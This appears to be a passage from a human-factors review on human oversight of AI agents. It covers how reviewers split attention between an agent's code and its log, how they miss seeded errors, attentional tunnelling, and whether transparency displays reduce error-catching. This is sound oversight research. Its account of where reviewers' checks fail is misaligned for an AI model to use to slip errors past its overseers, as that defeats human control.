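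Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, looked for the same effect in three further experiments and found it in 26 of 30 statistical tests. They argue that people can report only what passes through working memory. Coordinating two tasks uses working memory, so people notice it even when the tasks barely interfere with each other.

People can also fail to notice real interference. In Derrick and Wickens's experiment, participants' ratings did not differ between pairing a task with itself and pairing it with a different task, although they performed reliably better with different tasks. Yeh and Wickens found weaker evidence, with the predicted effect in 15 of 36 tests and no significant effect in the opposite direction. If this carries over to code review, reviewers might rate a text log and a simple gauge as equally demanding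 even when the log makes them miss more errors.

Workload ratings can also undervalue a useful display. Yeh and Wickens gave people a difficult tracking task, with or without an extra symbol that predicted the cursor's movement. The symbol greatly improved their tracking, but their workload ratings understated the benefit. A designer who relied on such ratings might remove a helpful diagnostic.

Motivation can also make performance and self-reports give conflicting indications of workload. Yeh and Wickens cite an experiment in which a bonus improved performance but left people feeling at least as loaded. In another, people who couldn't keep up lowered their standards, performed worse and felt less loaded. An overwhelmed reviewer who starts to skim might likewise report that the work has become easier.

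Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, explain these results by proposing that performance and perceived workload depend on different factors. Performance depends on how much capacity people invest, how efficiently they use it and how much the tasks compete for it. Perceived workload increases with the capacity invested and the demands on working memory.

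Measures of workload sometimes agree, but not reliably enough for one to replace another. In *Dissociations among measures of mental workload*, Casper had 18 people compare the lengths of lines in two tasks at once, and difficulty affected their workload ratings, speed and accuracy. Matthews and colleagues tabulate ten performance measures from earlier experiments, and higher workload ratings went with significantly worse performance on only four. In a simulated surveillance mission with 150 participants, the correlation between rated workload and accuracy in identifying threats was close to zero (−0.02).

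### Why workload does not show the quality of oversight

Even a perfect measure of workload would not show how well someone oversees an agent. A reviewer may report a low workload because the screen makes checking easy, or because they hardly checked anything. A high workload could mean that they read carefully or that they were confused.

Measuring workload alone can miss inattention, as research on partly automated cars shows. Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in workload between driving manually and supervising the automation. But people supervising it were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as using a phone.

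ISO similarly says that the detection response task has no direct relationship to crash risk. A driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds may have a low cognitive load but be in great danger. Workload measures are more useful for explaining why a catch rate fell, once another measure has shown that it did.

### Seeded errors and signal detection

To measure the catch rate directly, an experimenter has to seed the work with errors, such as the missing permission check in the invoice page. The reviewer should get credit only for identifying the seeded error, since they might reject the change for an unrelated reason.

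A reviewer could catch every seeded error by flagging every file, so experiments based on signal detection theory include clean files as well as faulty ones. The hit rate is the share of faulty files that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean files flagged. Experimenters have to check the clean files carefully, because agents' code may contain errors that nobody planted. If a reviewer flagged one of these, it would be wrongly counted as a false alarm.

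Signal detection theory assumes that each file looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who flags any file above a certain threshold. Faulty files look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but some sound files look more suspicious than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that the threshold is above the midpoint, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence to flag a file.

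d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64.

Suppose two reviewers each read 20 faulty files and 80 clean ones:

| Reviewer | Faulty files flagged | Clean files flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 2.17 | 0.56 |
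| B | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1.05 | 0.00 |

A and B both have a catch rate of 70%, but A is much better at telling faulty files from clean ones. B achieves the same rate by flagging more readily. If B became strict enough to flag only 5% of clean files, its catch rate would drop to about 28%.

These formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and clean files. Derrick and Wickens thought such assumptions could not hold in their two-minute trials, so they used an alternative called A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. On this measure, A scores 0.90 and B 0.79.

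Too much trust in the agent can lower d′ as well as raise c, so a drop in d′ does not necessarily mean that the reviewer is overloaded. Suppose A sees a green test result and stops reading half the files. A's hit rate falls to 35% and the false-alarm rate to 2.5%, so d′ drops to 1.57 and c rises to 1.17. An eye tracker could help identify the cause by showing that A never looked at those files.

### A dual-task test of a review screen

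Derrick and Wickens's experiment is a useful model for testing a review screen, because they measured each task alone and then recorded the losses on both when people combined them. A version for code review would have three conditions:

- **Output alone:** reviewers see only the changed code and look for seeded errors in it.
- **Diagnostics alone:** reviewers see only the plan, log and test results, and look for seeded problems there, such as a command that deletes a failing test.
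- **Both together:** reviewers see everything and look for both kinds of error.

All reviewers should practise first and get the same time per change in every condition. If the same people take part in all three conditions, they need different changes in each, because they would remember the errors in changes they had already seen. The experimenter should therefore vary the order of conditions and rotate the changes, so that each change appears equally often with and without the other panel.

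The results might look like this:

| Errors caught | Task alone | Both together | Decrement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the code | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| In the diagnostics | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Both decrements matter because reviewers can maintain their performance on one task by putting less effort into the other. Derrick and Wickens asked participants to give two tasks equal priority and paid bonuses for keeping up both, but people still divided their effort differently. One participant's decrement was 0.57 on a visual search task and 1.54 on the tone judgments done at the same time, so measuring only the search task would have missed most of the loss.

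The test also needs clean changes, to measure false alarms. Suppose the false-alarm rate fell from 20% to 11% as the catch rate for code errors fell from 60% to 45%. Sensitivity would be 1.1 in both conditions, so the reviewers would be just as good at telling faulty code from clean code, but less willing to flag code as faulty. A designer would then have more reason to check whether the diagnostics were too reassuring than whether they required too much reading.

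The experimenter could separate the log's benefit from the distraction it causes by planting some code errors that leave a clue in the log and others that don't. If reviewers caught fewer of the errors without a clue when they had the log than when they didn't, that would show the distraction. The catch rate for errors with a clue would show whether the log's help outweighs it.

### How many seeded errors the test needs

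A small test can easily mislead. The drop from 14 to 11 errors out of 20 in the earlier hypothetical test could well be due to chance. The number of errors needed in each condition is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p is their average. 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The formula gives 173 independent seeded errors per condition for a fall from 60% to 45%, and 294 for the smaller fall in the diagnostics, from 80% to 70%. At ten minutes per change and one code error in each, 173 errors would take about 29 hours of reviewing per condition, not counting clean changes.

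"Independent" is a strict requirement. A skilled reviewer tends to catch most errors and a tired one tends to miss them, so ten results from one person contain less information than single results from ten people. If different people take part in each condition, the experimenter has to multiply the sample size by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of errors each reviewer sees and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The test then needs 329 errors per condition instead of 173, or 33 reviewers instead of 18. Using the same reviewers in every condition can reduce this number, because it compares each person with themselves. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, since the log may distract some people more than others.

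Reusing the same errors across reviewers creates a similar dependence. If a hundred reviewers all look for the same five errors, the experiment yields 500 results, but one unusually obvious error could still distort the catch rate. More reviewers would not fix this, so the experiment also needs a wide range of errors.

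## What happens when attention moves between panels

A reviewer can't read the code and the agent's log at the same time, so they have to switch between them. What they catch depends on how they divide their time between the panels and how much they lose with each switch.

### Predicting where people look

The SEEV model predicts how people divide their looks between several places. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and much of the evidence for the model comes from pilots. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, added it to a program that simulates pilots at work. The model gives each area of a display a score:

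P(area) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

The capital letters are properties of the display, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property guides the viewer. The program sets the properties as follows:

- Salience (S) applies to events, such as a warning light. It ranges from 1 for a change with no increase in brightness to 4 for repeated flashing.
- Effort (EF) is the angle between the area and the place where the viewer is now looking, divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1.
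- Expectancy (EX) is how much the viewer expects to find something new there. The modeller judges it from how often events occur, and sets it to 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1.
- Value (V) is the importance of each task multiplied by the area's relevance to that task, added up over all tasks.

P stands for probability, but the sum can exceed 1. In a simulation, the probability that the eye stays on its current area or moves to a competing one is proportional to each area's score.

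Suppose the reviewer of the invoice page watches the agent while it works. Finding faults in the code has an importance of 0.8, and following the agent's progress has an importance of 0.2. The code panel is highly relevant to finding faults and slightly relevant to following progress, and the log's relevance is the reverse. The log changes constantly, while the code changes only when the agent saves an edit. The panels are 20 degrees apart, nothing is flashing, and all the weights are 1. These numbers are illustrative.

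| | Code panel | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Expectancy | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Value | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Score if the reviewer is already looking there | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| Score if the reviewer is looking at the other panel (0.22 less, for effort) | 0.98 | 1.24 |

A reviewer looking at the code moves to the log with a probability of 1.24 ÷ (1.20 + 1.24), or 51%. The probability of moving back is only 40%. In the long run, 56% of looks go to the log, although the code is almost twice as valuable. If an alert with a salience of 4 starts flashing in the log, the probability of moving from the code to the log rises from 51% to 81%.

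Once the agent has finished, neither panel changes any more, so expectancy drops to 0 for both and the code gets nearly three quarters of the looks. The model therefore predicts that people neglect the code when they watch an agent live, but neglect the log when they review finished work. This assumes that the reviewer still cares most about finding faults. If passing tests have persuaded them that the code is fine, the code's value falls and they may neglect it in the finished review too.

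A missing permission check doesn't move, light up or change. Of the factors in the formula, only value could draw the reviewer's eye to the faulty branch, and only if the reviewer already suspected the old e-mail links.

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that the model accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots looked at different areas in three studies of light aircraft, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

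*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) provides some weak support from programming. The study recorded the screens of ten experienced developers as they used GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar application. The four who both passed many tests and explained their work well spent 24.7% of the session watching the agent run and 1.5% browsing the source code. This fits the prediction for live watching, but the 1.5% excludes time spent inspecting the agent's changes, and a screen recording can't show where someone is looking. These four also checked the running application more than the others did, so they may have had good reason to browse the code so little. Another participant passed 112 of the 136 tests but could not explain the solution, and admitted to not really looking at any files.

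Eye tracking should provide better data. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's gaze while they worked with a coding agent, and *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer has viewed.

### What a switch costs

Moving attention between panels takes little time when both are visible. SEEV simulations allow about three eye movements a second. Checking a log behind a tab takes longer, because the reviewer has to click, wait for it to load and find the right place.

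Resuming the interrupted task is usually the harder part of switching panels. A reviewer who leaves a branch half read has to find the line again and remember what they were trying to work out. Reading the log interrupts the review even though it is also part of the job. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) note that people who supervise several robots have similar secondary duties, which still interrupt their monitoring. The reviewer may also forget to go back, since an unfinished branch looks the same as a finished one.

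While the reviewer looks at one panel, the other may change. The 2009 paper on pilots pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as an engine failure or another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 32% of these events on average. For events outside the window, they missed 50% of those that came as a complete surprise, but only 23% of those that followed an earlier failure. Differences in cockpit displays between the studies may explain part of that gap. In general, people are poor at noticing changes that are unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their gaze.

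An agent's edit can meet all three conditions. If the agent rewrites the fourth file while the reviewer is reading the log, the reviewer may return to the code without realising it has changed, which can't happen in a review of finished work.

### When overloaded people switch

*Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) builds on SEEV to model how people with too much to do at once repeatedly decide whether to continue their current task or switch to another. The model is based on 31 experiments.

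People preferred to stay with their current task, and did so about 60% of the time across 25 estimates (confidence interval 58% to 62%). They also preferred easier tasks. In 11 experiments that offered a choice, they picked the easier task over the harder one 63% of the time, give or take 5 points.

In the model, people are also more likely to switch to a task that is salient, interesting or important, but the experiments were too few to show how strong each influence is. Importance may have less influence than one would hope. In a laboratory study with four tasks, people favoured a salient, easy task over one they rated as more interesting and more important.

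The log is attractive to a reviewer who is struggling with a difficult branch, because it moves and its sentences are easier to follow than the code. Once the reviewer is reading the log, they may stay there, both because people tend to continue what they are doing and because the code is harder. They may not return to the code even if they know it matters more.

However, the preference for staying is too small to explain long neglect by itself. Someone with a 40% chance of switching at each decision will switch after 2.5 decisions on average. At the model's rate of roughly 0.7 seconds per decision, that takes less than two seconds. The evidence is also narrow, because many of the experiments told people to choose at random and to do two tasks equally often, and many did not involve true overload. But people switched less often when the tasks were harder, and the 2015 paper suggests that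 switching may almost stop under a high load.

### Staying too long in one place

A person experiencing attentional tunnelling focuses on one source of information for so long that they neglect others that matter. The crew of one airliner concentrated on a possible landing-gear fault, stopped monitoring their altitude and crashed into the Everglades.

*Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) describes an experiment that produced the effect with a ground robot. Participants steered the robot around a target, using its video feed to read the words on each side. While they were doing this, the robot reported a low battery and started to drive back to base. The screen showed the problem in three places. The battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the control mode flashed twice, and the mission status changed to "Back to base".

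Eight of the 12 people in the control group kept trying to read the target. They were surprised by the robot's behaviour but said they had noticed none of the three changes, even though they had practised handling a low battery shortly before. For another 11 people, the screen removed the video for one second, showed an explanation in its place for three seconds, and then brought the video back with the explanation on top. All 11 noticed the fault, and ten let the robot go home. The other thought there was enough power left to finish. The experiment can't show whether removing the video was necessary, because the explanation also appeared where people were looking and the robot stopped in the meantime.

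Here people watched the work and neglected the diagnostic displays, but the opposite can also happen. Some cockpits have a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route for the pilot to follow. In the pooled simulator studies, pilots with this display missed 55% of completely surprising events outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without it. An agent's plan is similar, since it shows a clear route that a reviewer can follow without checking anything outside it.

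A list of warnings can have a similar effect. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), people supervised three or six simulated robots on a map, with a list of the robots at the side. Every five seconds a robot strayed from its path, and they had to steer it back. In half of the trials, the list showed a warning icon beside any robot that had strayed, while in the other half people could spot a straying robot only by watching the map.

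The warnings helped the 21 participants in the analysis respond sooner, by 2.1 seconds on average with six robots and about one second with three. But more than half said that once they had the warnings, they stopped monitoring the robots on the map and used it mainly to steer them back. One participant reported losing sight of the other robots.

Bahodi and colleagues conclude that the warnings made people lose their overview of the map. They base this on interviews, since the study did not track eye movements or test what people knew about the rest of the map. Ignoring the map was also sensible in this task, because a warning appeared whenever a robot strayed, but it would be a bad strategy for the invoice page, where no warning marks the fault. An experiment in which some robots strayed without a warning would show whether people who rely on the list miss those robots.

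### Looking without seeing

People can also look straight at something and not notice it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness when the object is unexpected and the person is busy with another task. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* summarises the best-known experiment on experts, in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

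Expertise protects only partly against inattentional blindness. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that the radiologists did slightly better than novices, none of whom saw the gorilla in the same test. But it also argues that expertise can sometimes make this blindness worse.

A reviewer checking whether the code follows the agent's plan could read the faulty branch and miss the fault in the same way. If the plan does not mention permissions, a missing permission check does not conflict with it. The comparison is weaker for a reviewer looking for security faults, because the fault is then a target of the search, like a nodule, rather than a surprise. But after finding one fault, even that reviewer may miss another. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites evidence that radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image become less likely to notice others.

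Tunnelling and inattentional blindness need different remedies. Moving a warning next to the code could help someone who never looks at the warning, but it won't necessarily help someone who looks at the code with the wrong question in mind. Gaze data can help distinguish the two. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) found distinct gaze patterns for different kinds of failure to detect warnings, though researchers would still need to test this with text. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible design. Doctors interpreted written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*.

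### Supervising a web agent on a split screen

The study closest to the two-panel problem, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), concerns agents that use a web browser. It used 16 purpose-built websites that resembled online shops, social networks and video services. Each contained one "dark pattern", a page design that manipulates users, such as an already ticked box to share personal data or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart.

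The researchers first ran six agents on the sites without supervision. The best, OpenAI's Operator, avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user for confirmation on the other five.

Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation. When supervising, they watched a recording, so that Operator's behaviour was the same for everyone. One panel showed the agent's plan as text, and the other showed its actions on the website. Participants could pause the video. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. After each task, they filled in a questionnaire and explained their decisions in an interview.

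Most supervisors switched between the two panels, though some relied on the plan alone. Eight described switching, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice. One assumed that Operator had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Tang and colleagues argue that interpreting the agent left people with less attention for the page.

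Participants said they had not noticed anything manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Each condition had 176 answers, from 22 people doing eight tasks each, so the difference is only about 12 answers and could easily be chance.

Yet supervision often led to better outcomes. Averaged over all 16 designs, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%. It was higher for ten designs, the same for four and lower for two. Tang and colleagues write that avoidance improved in 14 of 16 tasks, but their table supports this only if the four ties count as improvements. Each of the two declines reflects a difference of only one or two people, because only about 11 people saw each design in each condition.

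Splitting the results by what Operator did when it was unsupervised helps to explain the rise:

| Designs | Avoidance by people working alone | Avoidance by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator avoided unaided | 90% | 98% |
| 5 on which Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

On the first 11 designs, supervisors could succeed by letting the video play, because Operator often avoided the manipulation by accident. For example, an agent that takes the first reasonably priced product is unaffected by a false claim that another product is about to sell out. The supervisor then gets credit for avoiding a manipulation that neither of them detected.

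The other five designs gave people more to do. Supervisors almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it. With these requests, avoidance rose from 33% to 80% on the page with the ticked box, but fell from 40% to 25% on a site that made optional registration look compulsory.

Supervisors were also cautious, often ending a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending a task avoids any manipulation on the page, even one the supervisor hasn't seen. In signal detection terms, supervisors may have lowered their threshold for objecting without getting better at telling honest pages from manipulative ones. The study can't test this because every site contained a manipulation, so there was no false-alarm rate to measure.

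Self-reports can't show why people noticed less. A participant who answers "no" may never have looked at the manipulative element, may have looked without seeing it, may have seen it and thought it was normal, or may have forgotten it before filling in the questionnaire.

Tang and colleagues attribute the lower awareness to attentional tunnelling, and some of the interviews support this. Four participants said they had attended only to the item that Operator selected. Two others inspected only the browser tab that Operator had opened and missed the alternatives in other tabs. But they were watching a recording and could not open other tabs or scroll down the page themselves, so their limited view may explain some of what looks like narrowed attention. No one supervised with a single panel, so the study can't separate the effect of the split screen from the effect of handing over the work.

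## When showing a system's reasoning helps and when it adds load

Most supervisors in the split-screen study of a web agent said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Showing its reasons on the screen might have spared them the guessing, but would also have given them more to read while the web page kept changing. Researchers have tested this trade-off with drones, robots, ships and nuclear plants, and their results conflict.

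### Goals, reasons and predicted outcomes

Transparency means showing an automated system's goals, reasons, limits or predictions to the person who supervises it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) explains that some engineers use the word in nearly the opposite sense, calling a remote-controlled robot transparent if its operator can forget it is there.

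Many experiments follow the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, from a US Army report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The model has a matching level of information for each:

- Level 1 covers the agent's goals, plans and current actions.
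- Level 2 adds its reasons.
- Level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts, often with an indication of how uncertain they are.

For the invoice page, Level 1 information might be that the agent is editing the fourth file to keep old e-mail links working. Level 2 would add that customers still click on those links, and Level 3 would add a prediction that every old link will open an invoice and no test will fail. All of this could be true without showing the reviewer that the links also work for strangers.

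The levels are cumulative, and experiments often compare a display with only the first level to one with all three. If performance improves, it is hard to tell whether the reasons or the predictions helped.

### Two opposite predictions

One prediction is that transparency reduces workload. People who don't know why a system acted have to infer the reason from its behaviour, and may keep checking it because they can't tell whether it is on course. A display that gives the reason saves them that effort and leaves more capacity for the task.

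The other prediction is that transparency increases workload, because the display is one more thing to read. Under multiple resource theory, this is especially likely when the explanation and the work are both text.

Showing an agent's reasoning can both help a reviewer and add load, so the net effect depends on the size of each. Suppose a reviewer needs 40 seconds to work out why the agent changed its plan, but only 10 seconds to read its explanation. Reading the explanation saves 30 seconds if the reviewer needed to know why, and wastes 10 if they didn't. Reading every explanation therefore saves time overall only if the reviewer needed more than a quarter of them.

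In an experiment described in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people decided which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from an automated system. More transparency usually improves decisions in this task, but here it made no difference to accuracy or speed. One explanation the paper offers is that participants had already seen much of the relevant information in an earlier phase of the task, so the display added less. Another is that the experiment mixed missions with high and low transparency.

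### What the reviews found

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments, more than half of them military. Only two found that transparency increased workload. In one, people's gaze rested longer on the displays. In the other, NASA-TLX ratings rose, mainly on the scale for physical demand, and the experimenters suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical work. The other experiments with workload results found no change or a decrease. Nine experiments measured situation awareness, and transparency either improved it or had no effect.

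Showing a system's reasoning helped most clearly when people had to accept or reject its proposals. Three experiments of this kind found that people judged the proposals more accurately, and none found higher workload. The evidence is weaker for people who only monitor a system, a role closer to watching an agent live. Participants had this role in six experiments, but few of these measured their performance, since they had little to do except watch. In 12 of the 17 experiments, the participants were not experts in the work.

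An older review of five early experiments, Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, found less favourable results. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding further information made it worse in two of the experiments. Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who helped to develop the SAT model, write that performance in their experiments consistently improved as agents became more transparent, but Chen and Barnes were also among the researchers who ran those two experiments.

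Two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about whether transparency improves performance. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. But *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi) pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

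We would expect an uncertain average like Rajabiyazdi's if some displays help and others do harm, so the result does not show that transparency has no effect. The two analyses may also have pooled different kinds of performance.

### Better decisions, but not necessarily more errors caught

The finding that people depend more on transparent automation complicates the finding that they become more accurate. If a system is usually right, people can improve their score just by agreeing with it more often. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 75 are correct:

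| | Less transparency | More transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 60 of 75 (80%) | 69 of 75 (92%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 of 25 (60%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Right decisions in total | 75 | 81 |

In this hypothetical example, accuracy rises from 75% to 81%, although people catch fewer of the system's errors. Reporting only total accuracy would make this look like a success. For someone overseeing an agent, the middle row matters most because it corresponds to the catch rate.

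*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes one of the most favourable experiments and reports these numbers separately. 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. The system recommended a vehicle for each mission and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, it showed only how it had weighted the three criteria. For the other half, it also showed how it had made its calculations and the predicted effects of conditions such as rain.

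With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the correct advice and were better at telling correct advice from wrong. They also decided faster and reported a lower workload. But the paper notes that two earlier experiments with similar tasks found a bias towards agreement. People in those experiments got better at telling good advice from bad, mostly by accepting more correct advice rather than by rejecting more wrong advice. In a third experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice.

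People may also check less when they can see the system's reasons. Loft and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found that transparency did not change accuracy or workload, but made people verify the automation less and decide faster. This saves time if the checks were unnecessary, but an overseer who checks an agent's code less might miss errors that those checks would have caught.

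### Control rooms with licensed operators

Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency with licensed nuclear operators in three experiments, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe. In the first two, automation controlled individual components while the operators ran the plant. The transparent versions showed automatic activity next to the components on the main displays, gave details on dedicated displays, and used words and pictures to show what the automation was doing. Operators with this information felt their workload was lighter, responded faster to disturbances and detected more deviations.

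The second experiment also suggests that giving reasons helped. Operators rated their situation awareness higher when messages named both the failed equipment and the cause of the fault. In the first experiment, messages named only the failed equipment, and transparency did not improve these ratings.

The third experiment had a different result. An agent carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant while operators watched and intervened if it was interrupted. Without transparency, operators had to infer the agent's progress from the plant's own readings. The transparent version added two displays that showed the current step, any alerts, and the actions completed and still to come. The displays did not change workload, situation awareness or success in reaching the plant's goals, but operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less of its information.

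This is close to what we would expect from the invoice example, since a display about the agent made people worse at finding faults in what the agent controlled. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators lacked the capacity to follow the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention. Another possibility is that the operators looked less at the plant because they took the agent's displays as enough evidence that all was well. The unchanged workload ratings fit that explanation at least as well, but ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

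### An Army experiment with an extra panel

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory appears to have stronger evidence that transparency adds load. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on one screen: pressing buttons to put out warning lights, changing radio settings when they heard their call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumping fuel between tanks to hold two of them at the right level.

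An automated system could take over any of the tasks when a model estimated that an aviator's workload was too high, and hand them back when the workload was too low. The researchers set the system's target score at 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on the joystick task, which they considered similar to a novice's performance or slightly better. In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act. The panel also let the aviators adjust how the system made its decisions, so they had more control as well as more information. In the opaque condition, they saw only the switches for the automation.

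The experiment also varied who controlled the handover. The system either suggested a change and let the aviator decide (the voluntary condition) or made the change itself (the forced condition). Every aviator completed a ten-minute block with each of the four combinations, in varying order.

Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures and report that the transparent panel significantly increased workload (p = .002, η² = .35, a large effect). They also state in their summary that the panel made people worse at multitasking and at monitoring the warning lights. They recommend hiding such panels by default during demanding operations and showing them only on request or in selected phases.

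However, the averages they publish point the other way:

| Measure | Hidden, forced | Hidden, voluntary | Shown, forced | Shown, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
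| Return looks to the joystick task | 4.08 | 3.19 | 3.05 | 2.82 |

The multitasking and warning-light scores are negative in the original table because Vogl and colleagues say they reversed them so that a higher number would always mean a higher workload. The average multitasking score is −0.63 without the panel and −0.80 with it, and by their rule the lower number means less workload and better performance. The same rule applies to the warning-light scores. Vogl et al. (2024), which describes the software, gives a formula in which faster responses to the lights earn higher scores.

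The panel alone made a significant difference on only these two of the ten workload measures. NASA-TLX ratings were almost identical with and without it (p = .765), and aviators' ratings during the task did not differ significantly either. Vogl and colleagues do not explain the contradiction. They may have lost track of the reversed scores when they interpreted the combined measure, or the table may be wrong. Until someone checks the original data, the experiment is poor evidence that transparency increases workload.

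The results on situation awareness are similarly inconsistent. The researchers froze the simulation and asked participants what was happening, what it meant (comprehension) and what would come next (projection). Vogl and colleagues write that comprehension and projection were both better without the panel. In their table, comprehension averaged 0.78 without the panel and 0.70 with it, but projection was more than twice as high with the panel. Their conclusion also credits transparency with supporting projection.

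The scoring method could explain the conflict over projection. The researchers write that higher scores always meant better awareness, but they also describe the score for answers on a continuous scale as a deviation from the true value. Unless they reversed that score, a high one could mean a large error. The questions also have limits, since one projection question was about how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which has little to do with flying or with what the automation would do.

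The fall in comprehension is better evidence of harm, and most of it occurred when the system forced the handovers. One comprehension question was which tasks the system had automated in the previous round. People might find this harder to remember if they had not controlled the handovers themselves, but that does not explain why an extra panel about the automation made it even harder.

Eye tracking also suggests that the panel drew attention away from the tasks. With the panel visible, aviators looked back at the joystick task 19% less often and at the fuel task 12% less often, but their scores on these tasks did not change significantly. They may have had attention to spare, or the automation may have kept their scores up while it was in control.

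### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The displays' location may explain why they helped in the first two control-room experiments but did harm in the third. The harmful displays were separate from the plant's own, while the helpful ones were partly built into the main displays. But the first two experiments also had some dedicated displays, and the third used a different agent and gave operators a different role. A test of location would show the same information in both places and change nothing else. Format may matter too. Gegoff and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found faster decisions and lower workload with more transparency, and attribute this to their use of icons and graphics where other experiments had used text.

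The amount of competing work should also matter, since a person with nothing else to do can read an explanation without neglecting another task. The students choosing vehicles dealt with one decision at a time. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* made a similar task harder by cutting the time for each decision from 25 seconds to 12. People became less accurate and felt a higher workload. Transparency still improved their accuracy overall, but did not protect them from the effects of the shorter deadline. Time pressure alone therefore doesn't seem to make a helpful display harmful, but a second task that changes while the person is reading might.

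Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the experiments measured. In the vehicle experiments, participants needed to read the extra information because it was about the decision they had to make. They had little else to attend to, so these experiments could not show whether the information made them neglect other things. The third control-room experiment measured whether people noticed faults outside the agent's displays, and found that they noticed fewer when given the extra information. A reviewer with a log and six files of code is in a similar position, because reading the agent's explanation of its plan does not check the code.

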